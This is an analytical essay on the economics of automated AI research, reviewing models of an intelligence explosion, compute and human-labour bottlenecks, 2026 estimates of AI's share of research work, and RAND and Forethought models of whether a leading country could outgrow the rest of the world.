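In the theory of meek models, a developer with a fixed budget catches up partly because algorithms improve at the same rate for everyone. That might no longer be true if AI systems did the research. The developer with the best models could find better algorithms sooner, use them to build better models, and pull further ahead, even if each discovery were harder than the one before.

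In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, even if AI did all the research, because diminishing returns could outweigh the feedback from AI improving AI, or some other input could run short.

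### When research speeds itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software, because a company can use a better program almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. The paper estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. A model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so the company's models could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

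Economists often describe research with this equation:

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

Here *A* is the level of the software, *R* is research effort, and a choice of units removes the constant. The exponent φ measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

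When people do the research, *R* grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of the world's research effort at less than 5 per cent a year. In many fields that growth is needed just to keep improvement steady, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. But if AI does all the research, and a company can run twice as many AI researchers whenever its software becomes twice as efficient, then *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of the software becomes

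A^(φ + λ − 1)

Growth accelerates if φ + λ is more than 1, stays steady if it equals 1, and fades if it is less. The table shows all three cases with λ at 0.6. In each, software starts at a level of 1 and at first improves fast enough to double in about eight months.

| Years | φ = 0.5 (accelerates) | φ = 0.4 (steady) | φ = 0.2 (fades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 148 | 32 |
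| 8 | 9.8 million | 2,981 | 119 |

The formula for the accelerating case reaches infinity in year ten, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues point out that physical limits must eventually end any acceleration. Before then, a small difference in φ changes the outcome enormously. In all three columns, ideas become harder to find and extra researchers help less and less. Diminishing returns to research therefore don't rule out an explosion, because the research workforce may grow fast enough to make up for them.

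### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into a single number, *r* = λ / (1 − φ), and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. In the table, *r* is 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.75 in the fading one.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. But for two of the three fields, the 90 per cent interval extended below 1, and the widest ran from 0.38 to 2.71. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

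Chan and colleagues use averages from the three fields, λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, to estimate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Each doubling of the software level would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in one another's way. If λ and 1 − φ were both half as large, *r* would stay the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. The estimates of *r* are therefore better evidence of whether progress would accelerate than of how quickly.

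The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which misses work in neighbouring fields and probably much of what companies keep secret. Companies were rapidly increasing their computing power over the same period, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates of *r* too high. The estimates may instead be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

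*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the philosopher David Thorstad among the sceptics, who object that arguments for an intelligence explosion often depend on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth or about what extra intelligence would achieve. The wide intervals for *r* support the first objection. The second applies to the step from better software to more research effort. A company can run twice as many copies of a model if better software halves the computing power each copy needs, but software that makes the model more capable may not double the research it can do. Chan and colleagues call their own assumption on this point questionable. It could overstate the gain, but it could also understate it, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

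### Whether experiments run short

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines what happens if the number of AI researchers explodes while the computing power for experiments stays fixed.

The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Researchers can replace most experiments with careful thought when σ is high, but without experiments they soon run out of useful work when it is low. In this example, researchers and experiments matter equally at the start, and only the number of researchers grows.

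| Growth in researchers | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the research effort, which is saturation in the strict sense. The condition for acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress still accelerates only if φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1 and experiments account for half of research, only half of λ counts. The accelerating case above would then no longer accelerate, because 0.5 + 0.3 is less than 1. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if φ is above 1, meaning that discoveries become easier as they accumulate. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, because a fixed group of human researchers could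 then produce an explosion without AI.

One study estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers' pay. The companies shifted heavily towards computing, as expected if it can easily replace researchers, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

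But the best models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed far more computing power at the end of the period than at the beginning. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the scale of the best models, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. So the same data support an explosion under one assumption and rule it out under the other.

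Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but they could be wrong if the true ratio changed from year to year.

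Better algorithms alone do not remove the bottleneck, because they make experiments and full-sized models more efficient in the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would help. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-scale test would take. Researchers already make some predictions of this kind, and AI might become much better at making them.

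A shortage of experiments would slow the leader but not necessarily help the followers. Chips would become the scarce input in research, and a follower with equally capable AI researchers but a tenth of the chips could test far fewer ideas. There would be no intelligence explosion, but the company with the most computing power could still keep its lead.

### Weak links in automated research

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call tasks *weak links* if they hold back everything else because nothing can replace them. By Amdahl's law, if people still have to do 5 per cent of the work in a research project, the project can finish at most 20 times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

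The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. If only 0.5 per cent of the work still needs people, the project can finish up to 200 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology both increases the research done by each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the simple example, more efficient AI doesn't reduce the 5 per cent of work that needs people, because that requires AI with new abilities.

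Weak links can also occur inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a program with two necessary parts, only one of which AI researchers can improve. If each part uses half of the computing power, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress would then come in spurts, with rapid gains where results are easy to check and a stall once the neglected part uses most of the remaining computing power. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

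Training time could also be a bottleneck, because the longest runs take three months or more, however quickly the researchers think. Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how far that can go. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which automation can cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks, provided it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues found no good data on which tasks will resist automation longest.

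### How much research AI did in 2026

AI systems wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues report. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still could not solve some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

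The amount of code a company writes is an imperfect measure of its research, because it can write much more code without learning much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, although Anthropic reported an estimate of about four times for its own staff.

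Cunningham and colleagues used such reports to estimate how close AI research was to *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress gets faster without more chips or human researchers. They calculated that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the increase since coding agents appeared at about 9 per cent per point.

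Other estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises the index by about 4.5 points. Each point makes research 9 per cent more productive, so the doubling makes the next stage of research nearly 50 per cent more productive. It would have to be almost 90 per cent more productive to make up for the next doubling being harder. The researchers think the effect has been growing and could pass that threshold soon.

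The calculation relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which may be badly wrong. A better estimate would require, among other numbers, how much computing power companies' AI researchers use, but companies publish almost nothing about this. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's loss record might be an early sign of the feedback, unless it had a one-off cause.

AI could also become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *narrow* acceleration. It would probably extend to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and reach the wider economy much later. A company with such AI might have little effect on world output but a large advantage in finding flaws in other people's software.

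### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. If progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace, although AI might also help followers copy faster.

A lead in AI models is different from a lead in the whole economy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a country that becomes dominant through economic growth alone. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant, so the American economy would remain about eight times the size of the British one. But if AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Its growth rate might then rise with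 its size. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth much.

In the simplest version, an economy that starts at *Y0* has reached this size after *t* years:

Y = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. If *k* is 0.01, an economy of size 2 initially grows at 2 per cent a year and an economy of size 1 at 1 per cent.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
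|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 to 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 to 1 |

The leader pulls away only because it started larger. Both countries follow the same rule, and neither has better policies or cleverer people.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading among themselves, they would form the larger economy. If the United States starts at a size of 1 and the other countries at a combined size of 3, the same formula puts them at 1.4 and 30 after 30 years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own.

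Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give the United States that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would put the American share at about 70 per cent. The comparison is weak because the United States already produces a quarter of world output, so its share cannot rise eightfold. The calculation presumably multiplies America's output relative to everyone else's by eight instead. Britain also started with a tiny share, which is much easier to multiply. A group of allies could more plausibly reach that much, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

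No country makes everything it needs. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose output could double in a year or less might accept such a loss, because it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

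The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. A leader has to make discoveries that others can then copy. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of its results, made similar models easier to build. American AI would also be worth more when it worked with foreign factories and workers. For example, a German manufacturer might hire an American system to tell its staff how to build better robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the contract, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit.

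A government could forbid such sales, but this would cost its own companies money, and it would also have to stop spies, hackers and anyone who bought a robot to take it apart. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with such a determined effort. A group that had seized power might make that effort, or an alliance might extend today's chip controls against its rivals. Members of the alliance would have reason to worry about the precedent, because if 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

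### RAND's model of two economies

Davidson's follower falls behind because it is smaller. RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage, by Tobias Sytsma, adds several ways for a gap to feed on itself. It tracks two economies through three gaps: the quality of their AI technology (*x*), how widely they use it (*z*) and their hardware (*h*). The leader first gets a head start of three to 24 months. After that has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

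dx/dt = λ_x·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + λ_h·h

Each λ here is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink by itself, and is unrelated to the λ in the research equation. At a value of −0.14, a gap halves in about five years as followers copy and invest. The other letters describe links between the gaps. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income buys more hardware (μ). The term with τ holds back the use of AI when hardware is short. The income gap, *y*, is *x* + *z* when hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. All the gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means twice as much and a gap of 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

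Even if the technology and deployment gaps would each close by themselves, the links between them can make both grow. With plentiful hardware, this happens when

βρ > λ_x·λ_z

Suppose that both gaps would shrink on their own at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, it is 0.09 and the gaps widen. Copying is equally fast in both cases, but a leader that starts with an income lead of 22 per cent is only 3 per cent richer after 20 years in the first case and more than four times as rich in the second.

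The leader can pull further ahead of the follower even when hardware is scarce. It can spend its extra income on data centres, use AI more widely, learn from that use and earn still more. RAND calls this a hardware moat. If investment is slow, the income gap takes longer to widen, but it still widens.

The model also includes a "scaling wall" case, which is closest to what people imagine when they expect diminishing returns to disperse power. All three gaps shrink by themselves at a rate of 0.25 a year, experience improves the technology very little, and hardware severely limits the use of AI. After a six-month head start, the leader and follower return to rough equality. But the model assumes that the gaps shrink quickly, which is most of what an optimist would want to prove, rather than deriving this from diminishing returns to research or computing power.

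Nobody knows the true values, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times with random ones. These are the results after 20 years, averaged over the different head starts and speeds of investment.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The economies converge | 21% |
| The gap tends to widen but is less than a hundredfold | 28% |
| The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | 51% |

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-improving AI, meaning a positive λ_x. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others, and the link between technology and use for the remaining two. According to RAND's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

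### What the simulations assume

These percentages depend on the ranges from which the model draws its inputs, so they are not probabilities. RAND acknowledges this by describing the results as patterns rather than forecasts. The most important range is the one for λ_x, which is sampled uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62 per cent of that range is positive, so most runs start from the assumption that a technological lead reinforces itself.

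The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap depended heavily on how many had a positive λ_x. Roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had one, and 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the other 1,500 or so. If a quarter of the draws had been positive and these rates had stayed the same, about 24 per cent of all runs would have ended with a hundredfold gap, not 51 per cent.

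The upper limit of 0.50 is mostly a guess. RAND took Eth and Davidson's view that full automation could make software progress three to six times as fast. It assumed, for simplicity, that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the leader's gain never reaches the follower. If only an eighth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.26.

The model also keeps a positive λ_x constant for all 20 years. In the research equation, by contrast, acceleration depends on returns that could fall at any time and must eventually fall. RAND therefore shows what would happen if a lead in AI research kept reinforcing itself, but gives no independent evidence that it would. The model also assumes that copying gets no easier for followers as they fall further behind. In a footnote, Sytsma accepts that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap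 would stop growing at some very large but finite size.

RAND classes the runs in the middle row of the table as decisive advantages because the gap tends to widen, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, which few people would call domination. The head start also accounts for a good deal of some of the hundredfold gaps. The strongest two-year head start makes the leader's technology seven times as good as the follower's before any feedback begins.

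The simulations are more useful for comparing causes. RAND tested what happens if a follower responds once the leader is five times as rich, for instance by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research. A strong response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it. Responding earlier helped more than responding more strongly. In practice, a follower may not have these tools, since the leading country is currently the one restricting its rival's access to chips.

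The model leaves out other countries, alliances and trade in goods. It measures income, which a country may not be able to turn into political or military control.

Its least realistic assumption may be that AI can replace human labour perfectly. RAND admits that this removes diminishing returns to the use of AI. If a country has one unit of human labour and *n* units of AI labour, its effective labour is simply 1 + *n*, so the thousandth unit adds as much as the first. An appendix relaxes this with a formula in which people and AI are imperfect substitutes:

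L = (1 + n^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

Here again, σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. The appendix concludes that imperfect substitution makes the gap grow more slowly while people still matter to production, but doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. Once both economies use a great deal of AI, they behave almost as if AI could replace people perfectly.

That is correct only if σ is above 1. Suppose the follower has 10 units of AI labour and the leader has 100. With perfect substitution, the leader has 9.2 times as much effective labour. With σ at 2, it still has 7 times as much. With σ at 0.5, where human work is a weak link, it has only 1.09 times as much, and no amount of additional AI would raise that above 1.1. The leader could then buy ten or a thousand times as much AI as its rival and remain only slightly more productive, until its systems learned to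 do the work that still needed people.
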